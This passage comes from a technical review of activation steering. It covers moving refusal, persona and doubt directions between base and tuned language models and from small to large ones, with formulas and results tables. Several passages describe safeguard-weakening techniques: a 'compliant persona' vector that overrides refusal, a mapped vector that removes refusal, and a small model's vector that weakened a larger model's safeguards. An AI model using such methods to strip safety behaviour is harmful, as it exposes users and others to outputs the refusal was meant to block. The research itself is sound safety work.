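Sinii and colleagues then took vectors trained on one variant and added them to another of the same size. They report the share of the possible gain that carried over:

relative gain = (score with donor's vectors − score without vectors) / (score with own vectors − score without vectors)

A value of 1 means the borrowed vectors work as well as the recipient's own, and a negative value means they make the model worse.

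| Recipient | From base | From instruction-tuned | From maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B base | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B instruction-tuned | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B maths | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B instruction-tuned | 0.55 | 1.00 | −0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B maths | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 1.00 | 0.28 | – |
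| Llama 3.1 8B instruction-tuned | 0.74 | 1.00 | – |

Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the relevant directions. This conclusion fits the transfers from base to instruction-tuned models (0.94, 0.55 and 0.74) better than those in the opposite direction (0.38, 0.36 and 0.28). Transfers to and from the maths variants were unreliable.

The asymmetry may arise because a vector trained on a base model has to supply everything the model lacks, including the habit of setting out an answer, and most of that does no harm in an instruction-tuned model. A vector trained on an instruction-tuned model supplies only what that model still lacked, so a base model that receives it misses the rest. If this is right, training a vector on an already cautious model would be a poor way to make a base model more cautious. Training it on the base model itself, or subtracting the base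 model's activations from those of its tuned version, would capture more of the change.

### Making a base model act as an assistant

The LessWrong post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes an attempt to imitate instruction tuning as a whole. Its author trained one vector for each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, or three per layer in the best runs, to predict conversations from the Tulu-3 collection. The largest version had 276,000 trainable parameters, compared with the model's 4 billion parameters.

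The steered base model answered questions, referred to itself as an AI assistant and usually stopped at the end of its turn. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded it on 25 short conversations for instruction-following, helpfulness, coherence and correct stopping, and it scored nearly as well as the official instruction-tuned model. It was weakest at stopping. In one of the better runs, it completed six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's messages too, and problems appeared sooner with repetitive requests, such as a series of sums.

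The model stopped less reliably with vectors trained on 20,000 conversations than with those trained on 1,250, perhaps because the author also trained the vectors to predict the user's words. At about three times the trained strength, the model replied in Spanish, and past four times it ended its reply at once.

The post's title overstates the result, because training on a collection of instructions and answers is itself post-training, even if it changes only a few numbers. The experiment does suggest that the base model had already learned from its training text roughly how an assistant behaves, so that a set of constant shifts could bring that behaviour out. The evaluation was small and informal, and the author's impression of which runs were best did not always match the grades.

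Unfortunately, none of the four grades measured refusal. Models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on Tulu-3 in the ordinary way handled almost all harmful requests safely. An easy way to test whether constant vectors can express a refusal policy would be to check whether vectors trained on Tulu-3 can do the same.

The trained vectors are also much shorter than those paired subtraction would give. Their lengths are about 0.5 in the early layers and smaller in later ones, while in the post's chart the difference between the base and instruction-tuned models' activations is roughly 400 to 1,000 in most layers. This comparison partly exaggerates the gap, because small pushes at 36 layers add up and later layers can enlarge them. Even so, it suggests that fine-tuning may change activations far more than the behaviour requires.

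### A tuned model's own directions in a base model

A third option is to find a direction in the tuned model's activations by comparing two sets of prompts, then add it to the base model's activations. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) did this for instructions such as "use only lowercase letters" in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*. The vector doesn't capture the tuned model's whole persona, because it comes from a difference between prompts rather than between the two models.

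For each instruction, Stolfo and colleagues paired requests that included it with the same requests without it. They averaged the difference in activations at the last token and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a unit vector u. They did not choose a fixed strength for format instructions, but calculated one for each activation h:

c = z̄ − h · u

Here h · u measures how far the activation h already lies along the direction u, and z̄ is the average of h · u over prompts that include the instruction. If z̄ is 8, the method adds 5u when h · u is 3 and nothing when h · u is already 8. The size of the added vector therefore depends on the input, unlike the constant vectors discussed so far, but its direction stays the same.

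In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, vectors from the instruction-tuned model made the base model follow format instructions more often. In the 2B model, these vectors worked better than the base model's own, whether or not the prompt stated the instruction. A brevity vector from the tuned 9B model also shortened the base model's replies, and higher strengths shortened them further.

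So a direction computed from the model being steered is not always the best available. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that tuned models represent instructions more effectively because they follow them better. A base model may react only weakly to an instruction, which makes the difference between its two averages a noisier direction. But the advantage appeared in only one of two models, and a script checked each reply for properties such as the absence of commas or valid formatting. A separate test is needed to show whether a tuned model's refusal direction has a similar advantage in its base model.

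A contrast between prompts can capture the wrong feature. When Stolfo and colleagues built a vector from instructions not to use a certain word, adding it made that word more likely. The prompts with the instruction all contained the word, and its presence evidently affected the vector more than the "not" did. They solved this by building a vector for including the word and subtracting it. A vector from prompts about avoiding a dangerous subject might also make the model bring up that subject.

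### Separating the difference into features

Paired subtraction gives one vector for everything that fine-tuning changed. A crosscoder, the tool that Minder and colleagues used, tries to split that change into parts by describing both models' activations on the same text as weighted sums of shared features:

h_base ≈ Σ f_j b_j

h_tuned ≈ Σ f_j t_j

The number f_j is how active feature j is on that text, and it is the same in both sums. The vectors b_j and t_j are the feature's directions in the two models. If b_j is close to zero and t_j isn't, the feature appears to belong only to the tuned model. A researcher could then use t_j for a refusal feature as a steering vector and leave out the features for jokes or summaries.

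But b_j can also shrink to zero because of the penalty that crosscoder training usually adds to keep the number of active features small. This penalty is proportional to f_j times the sum of the lengths of b_j and t_j. Suppose a feature has an activity of 1, its true contribution is 1 in the tuned model and 0.15 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.4 per unit of length. For the tuned model, training minimises (1 − t)² + 0.4t, which gives t = 0.8. For the base model, it minimises (0.15 − b)² + 0.4b, which gives b = 0 because lengths can't be negative. The feature then looks exclusive to the tuned model, although the base model uses it too.

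A feature can also look exclusive because the crosscoder represents the same concept in the base model with a different combination of features. Minder and colleagues found both errors under the usual penalty. They reduced these errors by limiting how many features can be active at once, without penalising the features' lengths, and by measuring how much each supposedly new feature contributes to the base model's activations. Without this check, a researcher could conclude that a base model has no refusal feature when it has a weak one.

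## Whether refusal has the same direction before and after fine-tuning

Two studies seem to disagree about whether a base model already has something like its tuned version's refusal direction or fine-tuning creates one. Arditi and colleagues found that base models' activations already vary along the tuned model's refusal direction. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, extracted a refusal direction from the base and tuned models separately and found that the two differ.

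Both studies compare two sets of prompts inside one model. Neither subtracts one model's activations from the other's, as paired subtraction does.

Arditi and colleagues took refusal directions from chat models. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through each chat model and its base version, and measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the chat model's refusal direction. The similarity was higher on harmful instructions in the base models too. They concluded that fine-tuning probably reuses a representation from pretraining instead of building a new one.

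### Truthfulness directions barely change

For comparison, Du and colleagues computed a direction for truthfulness. They gave models simple statements, such as that a city is in a certain country, and subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, the directions from the base model and two fine-tuned versions were very similar.

They then used each direction to switch a model's verdict on a statement between "TRUE" and "FALSE". For false statements, let P be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The effect of steering is the share of the possible increase that it achieves:

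effect = (P after steering − P before) / (1 − P before)

If steering raises P from −0.9 to 0.7, the effect is 1.6 / 1.9, or 0.84. On six sets of statements, the official instruction-tuned Llama's own direction had effects of 0.62 to 0.88, and the base model's direction 0.66 to 0.90. In Mistral 7B, the two directions' effects never differed by more than 0.02.

This is good evidence that a truthfulness direction survives fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about abstention, because a direction that separates true statements from false ones might not separate questions a model can answer from those it can't.

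### Refusal directions do change

Du and colleagues used Arditi and colleagues' method to find refusal directions, with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. For Llama, they used both Meta's instruction-tuned version and a fine-tune of the same base model on Tulu-3. The base Llama's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with those of both tuned versions, although Du and colleagues show the values only as a heat map.

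Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports similarities above 0.9 between refusal directions computed from different samples of prompts, for both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

To test whether each direction controls refusal, Du and colleagues added it to a model's activations while the model processed 100 harmless prompts. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock refusal phrase. The table gives the percentage of prompts the model refused.

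| Model being steered | No steering | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 1 | 59 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu-3 fine-tune | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, official | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, instruction-tuned | 3 | 68 | 27 |

The base model's direction had very little effect in the official Llama and in Gemma, and a moderate effect in Qwen. But the Tulu-3 fine-tune refused more often with the base model's direction than the base model did. Du and colleagues suggest that the Tulu-3 model is more prone to refuse in general, and that later preference training may have reduced this tendency in the official Llama. However, the official Llama was not trained from the Tulu-3 model, so many other differences in training could explain the gap.

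### How fair the comparison is

The refusal test compared base and tuned models less evenly than the truthfulness test did. The tuned models used their official chat templates, while the base models used templates chosen to give the best output. In Llama, the selected directions came from the same layer but from three different token positions, which may account for some of the low similarity. But in Qwen and Gemma, both directions came from the same layer and position, and the base model's was still much weaker, so template and position can't explain all of the difference.

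The vector's length is another possible cause. Du and colleagues added each difference in means at its original size and did not try other strengths. If harmful and harmless prompts are closer together in a base model's activations, its vector will be shorter, and adding it will change the activations less. But the base model's direction was also generally less effective at removing refusal, a test in which the vector's length makes no difference.

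The base model's weaker direction may be more useful than the tuned model's own for adding caution. Both raised Qwen's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 85 to 100 per cent, but Qwen refused only 27 per cent of harmless prompts with the base model's direction, compared with 68 per cent with the tuned model's. Du and colleagues count the lower figure as poor transfer because they wanted to know whether the vector could force refusal. An operator who wants safer behaviour would prefer it, although refusing a quarter of ordinary requests is still far too many. Adding the tuned model's own direction at a lower strength might work as well or better, but the experiment did not test this.

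### From the tuned model back to the base model

Du and colleagues also conclude that refusal transfers from tuned models to base models. Their own tables cover only transfer from base to tuned models, so this conclusion depends on earlier experiments with Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 1 7B.

In those experiments, the base models also refused harmful requests, declining an average of 48 per cent of 100 such requests across the three families, compared with 90 per cent for the chat models. Both kinds declined about 3 per cent of harmless requests. Adding a refusal direction from either the base model or the chat model raised the base models' refusals of harmful requests to more than 88 per cent, but also made them refuse harmless requests.

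Pretraining data may be part of the reason. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, and their training text may have contained chatbot replies, including refusals. Llama 1's training text dates from before ChatGPT. The Llama 1 base model still refused about half the harmful requests, but usually in short, blunt statements. Steering it with its own direction often produced replies that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. Counting refusals by stock phrases can include such replies, since phrases like "I don't" and "I am unable to" can express either confusion or caution.

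The tuned-to-base result is therefore fairly convincing for the two recent families and less convincing for the older one. It also depends on what "base model" means. If a developer puts instructions and model-written answers into the pretraining data, the base model has already had some of the training that fine-tuning is supposed to add.

### Why both findings can be true

Arditi and colleagues measured the base model's activations along the tuned model's refusal direction. Du and colleagues extracted a new direction from the base model and tested whether it controlled the tuned model. An invented example shows how the two tests can give different results.

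Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The tuned model refuses whenever the first is above 3, and the second represents the topic of the request.

| | Average on harmful prompts | Average on harmless prompts | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (1, 5) | (0, 0) | (1, 5) |
| Tuned model | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |

The tuned model's direction lies entirely along the first number. The base model's harmful prompts score 1 along it and its harmless prompts score 0, so it separates them, as Arditi and colleagues found. But the two models' directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.2. Adding the tuned model's direction, (4, 0), to a harmless prompt in the tuned model raises the first number to 4 and causes a refusal. Adding the base model's direction, (1, 5), raises it only to 1, and the model answers.

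Multiplying the base model's direction by 4 would bring the first number to 4 as well. But it would also push the second number to 20, which could easily disrupt the reply, because the tuned model's average there is 0 on both kinds of prompt.

As in this example, most of what separates the two prompt sets in real base models is probably something other than a decision to refuse, such as topic or wording. The base Llama refused only 21 per cent of the harmful prompts in Du and colleagues' test, while the official tuned version refused 98 per cent. The separation that Arditi and colleagues saw could also reflect recognition of harmful content, which Zhao and colleagues found to be distinct from refusal.

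Clear separation or high cosine similarity does not show that a direction has a causal effect. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes this point about the length and angle of refusal directions. The steering results are better evidence. They are consistent with the base model having a weak version of the tuned model's refusal direction, which the difference in means computed on the base model largely misses.

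The change in the direction also reveals something about the difference between the two models. Let H and N be a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. With the same prompts, layer and token position for both models:

r_tuned − r_base = (H_tuned − N_tuned) − (H_base − N_base)

= (H_tuned − H_base) − (N_tuned − N_base)

The last line is the shift that fine-tuning caused on harmful prompts minus the shift it caused on harmless ones. The two refusal directions differ only if fine-tuning moved the two groups by different amounts. A single vector averaged over all prompts cannot reproduce that difference, so a researcher who uses paired subtraction to capture refusal should calculate each group's shift separately before averaging them.

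### Choosing a source variant

For an instruction-tuned target, these results favour a source that has also learned to refuse, though it need not be the target itself. When Du and colleagues added the Tulu-3 model's direction to the official Llama, the official model refused 98 per cent of harmless prompts, almost as many as with its own direction. The two models had different fine-tuning data but the same base model, which suggests that separate rounds of tuning can produce nearly interchangeable directions. However, this result comes from one pair of models, and the test measured only whether adding the direction could force refusals.

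To steer a base model, it is also reasonable to take the refusal direction from its tuned version. The base model's own direction can make it refuse, but is more likely to produce confused replies, as in Llama 1.

In a third case, someone fine-tunes a chat model further, for instance on medical text, and the model becomes less safe. The refusal direction moves during such training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked it in three models and found that it drifted gradually in all of them, changing most early on, often within the first pass through the data.

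The older direction can still be useful after this drift. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) tested the original chat model's direction in a Llama 2 7B chat model with further medical training. The method writes the direction into the model's weights instead of adding it to activations as the model runs. The test used the layer where the medical model's own direction was strongest for refusal. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 31 to 4 per cent. On another set of adversarial prompts the rate fell from 18.4 to 10.8 per cent, but on a third measure it rose from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent.

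So a direction from before fine-tuning can work well afterwards if the earlier model already refused reliably. The chat model in this study did, but the base models in Du and colleagues' experiments mostly did not. How reliably the source model refuses appears to matter more than whether it comes before or after the target in training.

### Finding a direction when the model rarely refuses

When no well-behaved variant is available, researchers have to extract a direction from a model that refuses too little. Arditi and colleagues' selection method works poorly on such a model because it looks for refusal words in the output. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) selects a direction from activations alone.

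They compute a difference in means at every layer and at each of the last five template tokens, which gives 160 candidates for a 32-layer model. They then score each candidate:

1. Find the tenth of the layers where harmful and harmless prompts produce the least similar activations.
2. Add the candidate while the model reads harmless prompts, and record the average activation at those layers.
3. Compare this average with the one that unsteered harmful prompts produce at the same layers.

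With a₊ for the steered harmless average and b for the unsteered harmful average, the score is

S_refuse = cos(a₊, b)

A second score measures the opposite change, and Siu and colleagues choose the candidate with the highest total. They exclude candidates from the last layers and those that greatly change the model's predictions on harmless prompts.

If b is (4, 3) and the unsteered harmless average is (4, 0), a candidate that adds (0, 3) scores 1, and one that adds (3, 0) scores 0.8. This comparison requires the model's activations to differ between harmful and harmless prompts, but it doesn't require the model to refuse anything.

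Siu and colleagues first tested the method on models with a system prompt that made them refuse everything. When all the prompts used to compute the candidate directions included this system prompt, the chosen direction still made Llama 3.1 8B refuse 95 per cent of harmless requests in normal use, but it made Qwen 2.5 72B refuse only 1 per cent. Qwen's figure was 63 per cent when only the selection prompts included the system prompt. For the larger model, the result therefore depended heavily on how the model responded to the two groups of prompts during extraction.

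They then tried the method on five weakly aligned models. Three were instruction-tuned models whose refusals they had suppressed, and two were community fine-tunes built to comply with everything. At a steering strength of 1, harmful compliance fell by 10 to 20 per cent, with little increase in refusals of harmless prompts. Higher strengths gave inconsistent results. One community model became safer at a strength of 1 but returned to about its original level of harmful compliance at 2, and the weakened Gemma 2 9B complied with more harmful requests at 2 and 3 than with no steering.

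That is a modest improvement, and it doesn't show that the method would find a good direction in a base model. The three weakened models had been through safety training, so traces of their former refusal mechanism probably remained. The two community models had also been trained further after pretraining. None of these studies used COSMIC's selection method on a base model and then tested the selected direction in its tuned version.

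### Refusal also depends on persona

Even a good refusal direction may not be enough if the target model isn't behaving as an assistant. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied how refusal interacts with persona in instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They extracted a "compliant persona" direction by comparing two sets of prompts, one telling the model to be compliant and the other telling it to be the opposite.

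Steering towards this persona sharply reduced refusal in both models, though many of the replies were incoherent. The persona direction had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it was not just the refusal direction reversed, which would give −1. The refusal direction was also nearly at right angles to the "assistant axis", the difference between a model's default assistant persona and other personas.

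Zhong and Li then tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction as well. Adding it at an early layer did not help. Adding it at one late layer raised Llama's refusal rate to 43 per cent, and adding it at two raised the rate to 66 per cent, compared with 97 per cent normally. In Qwen, adding it at one late layer restored the normal rate of about 70 per cent. They conclude that earlier layers compute whether the model should refuse, and that persona determines in later layers whether the model acts on the result.

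The evidence about which layers matter is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Cancelling the persona component at one late layer restored Llama's refusals almost completely, but that was also the layer where the persona had been added, so cancelling it mostly undid the steering. Cancelling it at an earlier layer inevitably failed, because the persona had not yet been added. The experiments do support the simpler claim that a change in persona can override refusal without pointing directly against the refusal direction.

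This could affect transfer between variants in two ways. A vector made by subtracting a base model from its tuned version contains persona as well as refusal, so it may change how often the target model refuses even if it has little similarity to the refusal direction. A refusal direction from a tuned model may also work less reliably in a base model that is continuing a document instead of answering as an assistant. Zhong and Li did not test base models, but steering the same base model with and without a chat template could test the second possibility.

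## Mapping a direction from a small model into a larger one

To steer a larger model with a smaller model's vector, a researcher first has to map the vector into the larger model's activation space. In Gemma 2, for example, an activation has 2,304 numbers in the 2B model and 3,584 in the 9B model.

The main experiments on mapping directions from a small model into a larger one used only directions from contrasts within a single model, so they don't show whether a difference between two model variants would keep its effect when mapped.

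### The transferability hypothesis

Bello and colleagues call their claim the linear representation transferability hypothesis. It concerns two models that share a tokenizer and learned from the same data. For some layer in each model, and for any text x similar to the training data, they expect that

h_large(x) ≈ A h_small(x) + p

where A is a matrix and p a fixed vector. For the Gemma pair, A contains about 8.3 million numbers. Bello and colleagues deliberately leave open how close the match must be, so the hypothesis has no clear point of failure.

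Their argument starts from the idea that models trained on the same text learn the same features. Let u(x) be the combination of features active in a text, as a point in a shared space with more dimensions than either model has. Each model then stores a compressed copy of that point:

h_small = P_small u + b_small

h_large = P_large u + b_large

The matrices P do the compressing and the vectors b are fixed offsets. To get from the small model to the large one, undo the first compression and apply the second:

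A = P_large P_small⁺

p = b_large − A b_small

Here ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none.

The mapping works only if the same features are active to the same degree in both layers, and if the small model represents the features that the larger one uses. The second condition limits what can be mapped from a small model to a larger one. The matrix A takes 2,304 inputs, so its outputs can span at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. If the larger model detects danger using a feature that the small one lacks, no affine map can supply that feature.

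Bello and colleagues looked for shared features with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features. They took 16,384 feature vectors from each model and used least squares to fit one matrix that maps the 9B model's vectors to the 2B model's. The remaining error had a norm (the square root of the sum of squared errors) of about 114, far below the figure for random matrices. It is doubtful that this is strong evidence, as they claim. If each feature vector has length 1, as is common in these tools, the 2B model's vectors together have a norm of √16,384 = 128. The matrix then left 114²/128², or 79 per cent, of the squared total unexplained. A fit to 16,384 unrelated vectors of the same length would leave about 78 per cent. The random matrices may have given larger errors only because their entries were larger.

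*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) directly measured how well a smaller model's activations predict a larger model's. On 10,000 samples of web and chat text, an affine map from Qwen3-1.7B explained 44 per cent of the variation in the 8B model's activations and 50 per cent in the 30B model's. Replacing the affine map with a small neural network raised these figures only to 47 and 51 per cent. The part of the relationship that Vitenko recovered is therefore nearly linear, but neither map explained much more than half of the variation in the larger model's activations.

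Other researchers have had less success with affine maps. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues mainly used non-linear maps, which they found faster and more robust to train. Bello and colleagues describe that study's results for affine maps as mixed or negative.

### Fitting the map

The fitting needs no examples of the behaviour to be steered, only ordinary text and access to both models' activations:

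1. Choose a layer in each model.
2. Run the same text through both models and record the two activations at each token. With a shared tokenizer, the tokens line up.
3. Find the A and p that make A h_small + p as close as possible to h_large on average.
4. Multiply the small model's steering vector by A.

Bello and colleagues fitted the maps for base models on ten million tokens of The Pile, a large public collection of text. For instruction-tuned models, they replaced a third of those tokens with chatbot conversations. Each map took about 200 minutes to fit on a single processor.

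Vitenko used only about 47,000 pairs of activations for each larger model, roughly 200 times fewer, and fitted the map by ridge regression. This minimises

Σ ‖A h_small + p − h_large‖² + λ × (sum of the squared entries of A)

The second term keeps the entries of A small, so that the map relies less on chance patterns in a limited sample. The number λ sets the strength of this term.

The penalty also makes the choice of fitting text more important. Suppose the source and target are each a single number, with source values of −1 and 1 and corresponding target values of −3 and 3. Ordinary least squares gives a slope of 3, while ridge regression with λ = 1 gives 6/(2 + 1) = 2. If the source values are only −0.1 and 0.1 and the target values −0.3 and 0.3, the true slope is still 3, but ridge regression gives about 0.06. Ridge regression shrinks the slope most for directions that vary little in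 the fitting text. A refusal direction may vary little in web pages, so the fitting text for transferring refusal should include requests that the models refuse. To transfer reasoning, Vitenko similarly added the models' own written reasoning to the web text.

### What to do with the added constant

The constant p belongs in the map for activations, but not in the map for a steering vector, because a steering vector is the difference between activations. Take a map from two dimensions to three:

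A = [[1, 0], [0, 2], [1, 1]], p = (5, 0, 0)

Let the source's average activation be (2, 1) on prompts with some property and (1, 0) on prompts without it. The steering vector is v = (1, 1). Now map the two averages:

A(2, 1) + p = (2, 2, 3) + (5, 0, 0) = (7, 2, 3)

A(1, 0) + p = (1, 0, 1) + (5, 0, 0) = (6, 0, 1)

Their difference is (1, 2, 2), which is exactly Av. The constant was in both averages and cancelled out.

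Bello and colleagues instead give the mapped steering vector as Av + p. In the example, this is (6, 2, 2), whose cosine similarity with the correct vector, (1, 2, 2), is only 0.70. The formula can also make different behaviours look alike. A second vector, (1, −1), correctly maps to (1, −2, 0), whose cosine similarity with (1, 2, 2) is −0.45. Adding p to both mapped vectors raises their similarity to 0.76.

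Adding the constant matters less when v is longer. If v is (10, 10), the result is (15, 20, 20), which has a similarity of 0.99 to the correct direction. The constant may also be a mistake in the paper's formula that isn't in the code. Anyone who reproduces the method should use the matrix alone, as Vitenko did.

The constant also cancels when v is the difference between the activations of a base model and its tuned version, provided the same map works for both. If each variant needs its own map, the difference between the mapped activations depends on both matrices and both constants.

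Leaving the constant out of the fit itself causes a different problem. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted a matrix with no constant in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. Suppose each activation is a single number, and source values of 1 and 2 correspond to target values of 11 and 12. A slope of 1 and a constant of 10 fit these values exactly. Without a constant, least squares gives a slope of 35/5 = 7, so a steering vector of length 1 comes out seven times too long. The error should be smaller in a real model, because some entry in the source activations may hardly vary and can stand in for the constant.

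### Tests from Gemma 2 2B to 9B

Bello and colleagues compared a mapped vector with a native one on 13 sets of two-choice questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it believes that humans are watching it. For each question they calculated

m = logit(answer showing the attitude) − logit(other answer)

They steered the 9B model with its own vector, then with the vector mapped from the 2B model. At each steering strength, they correlated the two sets of m values across the questions. The average correlation ranged from 0.73, for preferring immediate rewards, to 0.98, for believing that no human is watching.

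These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they mostly reflect how m already differed between questions before steering. Suppose three questions start with m at −2, 0 and 3, and the native vector adds 2 to each, giving 0, 2 and 5. A mapped vector that has no effect leaves −2, 0 and 3, yet the correlation between the two sets of scores is still 1. The average squared gap between the two sets would reveal such a failure. It was between 0.005 and 0.096, but Bello and colleagues don't report how far the native vector moved the scores, so it is hard to tell whether those gaps are small.

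In a separate test with 15 replies at each steering strength, a mapped vector for removing refusal worked about as well on the larger model as one derived from the larger model itself. No experiment tested whether a mapped vector could make the 9B model refuse more.

They fitted a map from the strengths of the 2B model's sparse autoencoder features to the 9B model's activations, and used it to carry over features for capital letters, dogs and French. These steered the 9B model more effectively than vectors mapped from the 2B model's activations. This is expected if the shared-features argument is right, since the map no longer has to recover the features from a compressed copy.

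### Steering towards refusal with mapped vectors

Huang and colleagues tested steering towards refusal only between models of similar size. They built a refusal vector in each of three chat models, using questions followed by a refusing or a complying answer, and mapped it to the other two. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that a steered model assigned to the refusing answer on 50 test questions. Each cell for mapped vectors has two figures, one for each source model.

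| Target | No steering | Own vector | Mapped, fitted on the refusal examples | Mapped, fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 74.2 | 88.7 | 88.6, 88.5 | 81.8, 85.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 92.2 | 94.4 | 94.6, 94.0 | 91.7, 92.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6 | 82.5 | 82.3, 82.7 | 80.0, 84.9 |

With maps fitted on the refusal examples, the mapped vectors match the native ones almost exactly. This may have little to do with what the models share. Write X_s and X_t for the two models' activations on the fitting examples, one row per example. The steering vector is a weighted sum of rows, wX_s, with positive weights for refusing answers and negative weights for complying ones. If the matrix T fits the examples perfectly, then X_sT = X_t, and

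(wX_s)T = w(X_sT) = wX_t

The right-hand side is the target's native vector. A perfect fit is normally possible when there are fewer examples than numbers in a source activation, and these models' activations have several thousand numbers. When the fit is perfect, the transfer indirectly computes the native direction from the target's own activations.

Maps fitted on examples of another concept avoid this problem. They transferred part of the effect to Llama 2, roughly the full effect to Llama 3.1 and none to Qwen2, which already favoured the refusing answer 92 per cent of the time. These results are better evidence of a shared structure, though 50 questions are too few to establish differences of a few points.

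The map is necessary. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have activations of the same length, so Huang and colleagues could also add one model's refusal vector directly to the other. Without the map, the probability of the refusing answer fell to 45 per cent in Llama 2 and 49 per cent in Llama 3.1, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The vectors had much less effect on written replies. GPT-4o mini scored each reply from 0 to 10 for refusal, and all three models scored slightly lower with their own refusal vector than without it. With vectors mapped using the refusal examples, scores rose in three of the six cases and fell in the other three. This is mainly a weakness of the vectors at the strength used, not of the maps, but success on two-choice questions is still a poor predictor of whether a model will decline a request.

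Huang and colleagues tested small-to-large transfer on harmful output. A vector from Qwen2 0.5B weakened the 7B model's safeguards more than it weakened the small model's. For this main test they again fitted the map on examples of the concept itself, so much of the mapped vector's strength may come from the 7B model's activations.

### Carrying a direction for doubt up to 235 billion parameters

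Vitenko ran the most thorough test of mapping a direction from a small model to a larger one, using a direction for expressed doubt. When Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before answering, they often stop to check it in a paragraph that starts with a word like "Wait" or "Hmm". Vitenko wanted to save tokens by removing unnecessary checks. This doubt is a form of caution distinct from refusal and abstention.

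The direction came from a pair of models trained to translate between activations and text. One describes an activation of Qwen3-1.7B in words, and the other turns a description back into an activation. Vitenko used them as follows:

1. Find 35 points in one written solution where the next paragraph opens with doubt.
2. Have the first model describe the activation at each point. The last paragraph of the description predicts what comes next.
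3. Replace that paragraph with a prediction that the solution simply continues.
4. Have the second model turn both the original and the edited description into activations, and subtract the original from the edited one.
5. Scale each difference to length 1, average them, and scale the average to length 1 again.

The result, N, is a contrast between two descriptions inside one model. Since it is a difference, the map's constant cancels, and Vitenko multiplied N by the matrix alone and rescaled it to length 1. During generation, the steering added it at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens:

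h' = h + α‖h‖N

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, so α = 1 adds a vector as long as the activation itself.

The table gives the results on 400 questions from MATH, a standard set of school competition problems, and the change in accuracy on 128 harder competition problems. "Doubt removed" is the drop in paragraphs whose first sentence contains a doubt marker.

| Qwen3 model | α | Tokens saved (%) | Doubt removed (%) | Accuracy without steering (%) | Accuracy change (points) | Accuracy change, hard problems (points) |
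|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.00 | 30.2 | 89.4 | 90.2 | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9 | 92.0 | 97.8 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2 | 87.9 | 99.0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1 | 91.3 | 99.2 | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The direction clearly works in models up to about 140 times the size of its source, but the savings are similar across sizes partly because of how Vitenko tuned the steering strength, α. For each larger model, Vitenko used separate development questions to find the strengths that lowered accuracy by at most one point and didn't cause too many runaway answers, then chose the one whose saving was closest to the small model's.

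The small accuracy losses on MATH are also less reassuring than they look, because the larger models solve nearly all of those questions. On the hard problems, their accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points. Vitenko attributes this to harder problems needing more of the models' checks, though the tests could not separate this from other effects of steering.

Several controls support the claim that N itself causes the savings. Random directions mapped the same way made the answers 3 to 7 per cent longer. Vitenko also built an ordinary difference-in-means direction, D, by comparing activations before doubting paragraphs with activations before ordinary ones. On the 8B model, a native D saved 26.7 per cent of tokens and a D mapped from the 1.7B model saved 22.0 per cent, so mapping lost about a sixth of the saving. This is the cleanest comparison of a mapped direction with a native one of the same kind.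 On the 30B model, the mapped D broke the accuracy rule at every strength tried.

The mapped N still saved more than either version of D, at 31.9 per cent, because the benefit of a better source direction outweighed the loss in mapping. Vitenko also built N from the larger models' own activations, using the small model's translators and the maps, and got almost the same vector, with cosine similarities of 0.96 for the 8B model and 0.95 for the 30B.

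The reverse direction, −N, is more relevant to someone who wants more caution. In the 1.7B model, steering along −N at α = 0.25 raised the number of doubting paragraphs from 29 to 53 per answer, with no clear change in accuracy. At α = 1, more than half the answers reached the length limit, and accuracy fell by 5 points. A separate direction, built by editing the descriptions to predict doubt, was almost at right angles to N and added no detectable doubt. Vitenko did not try −N in the larger models. The work covers only mathematics and one model family, so it provides little evidence of how a refusal direction would perform.

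### Matching the layers

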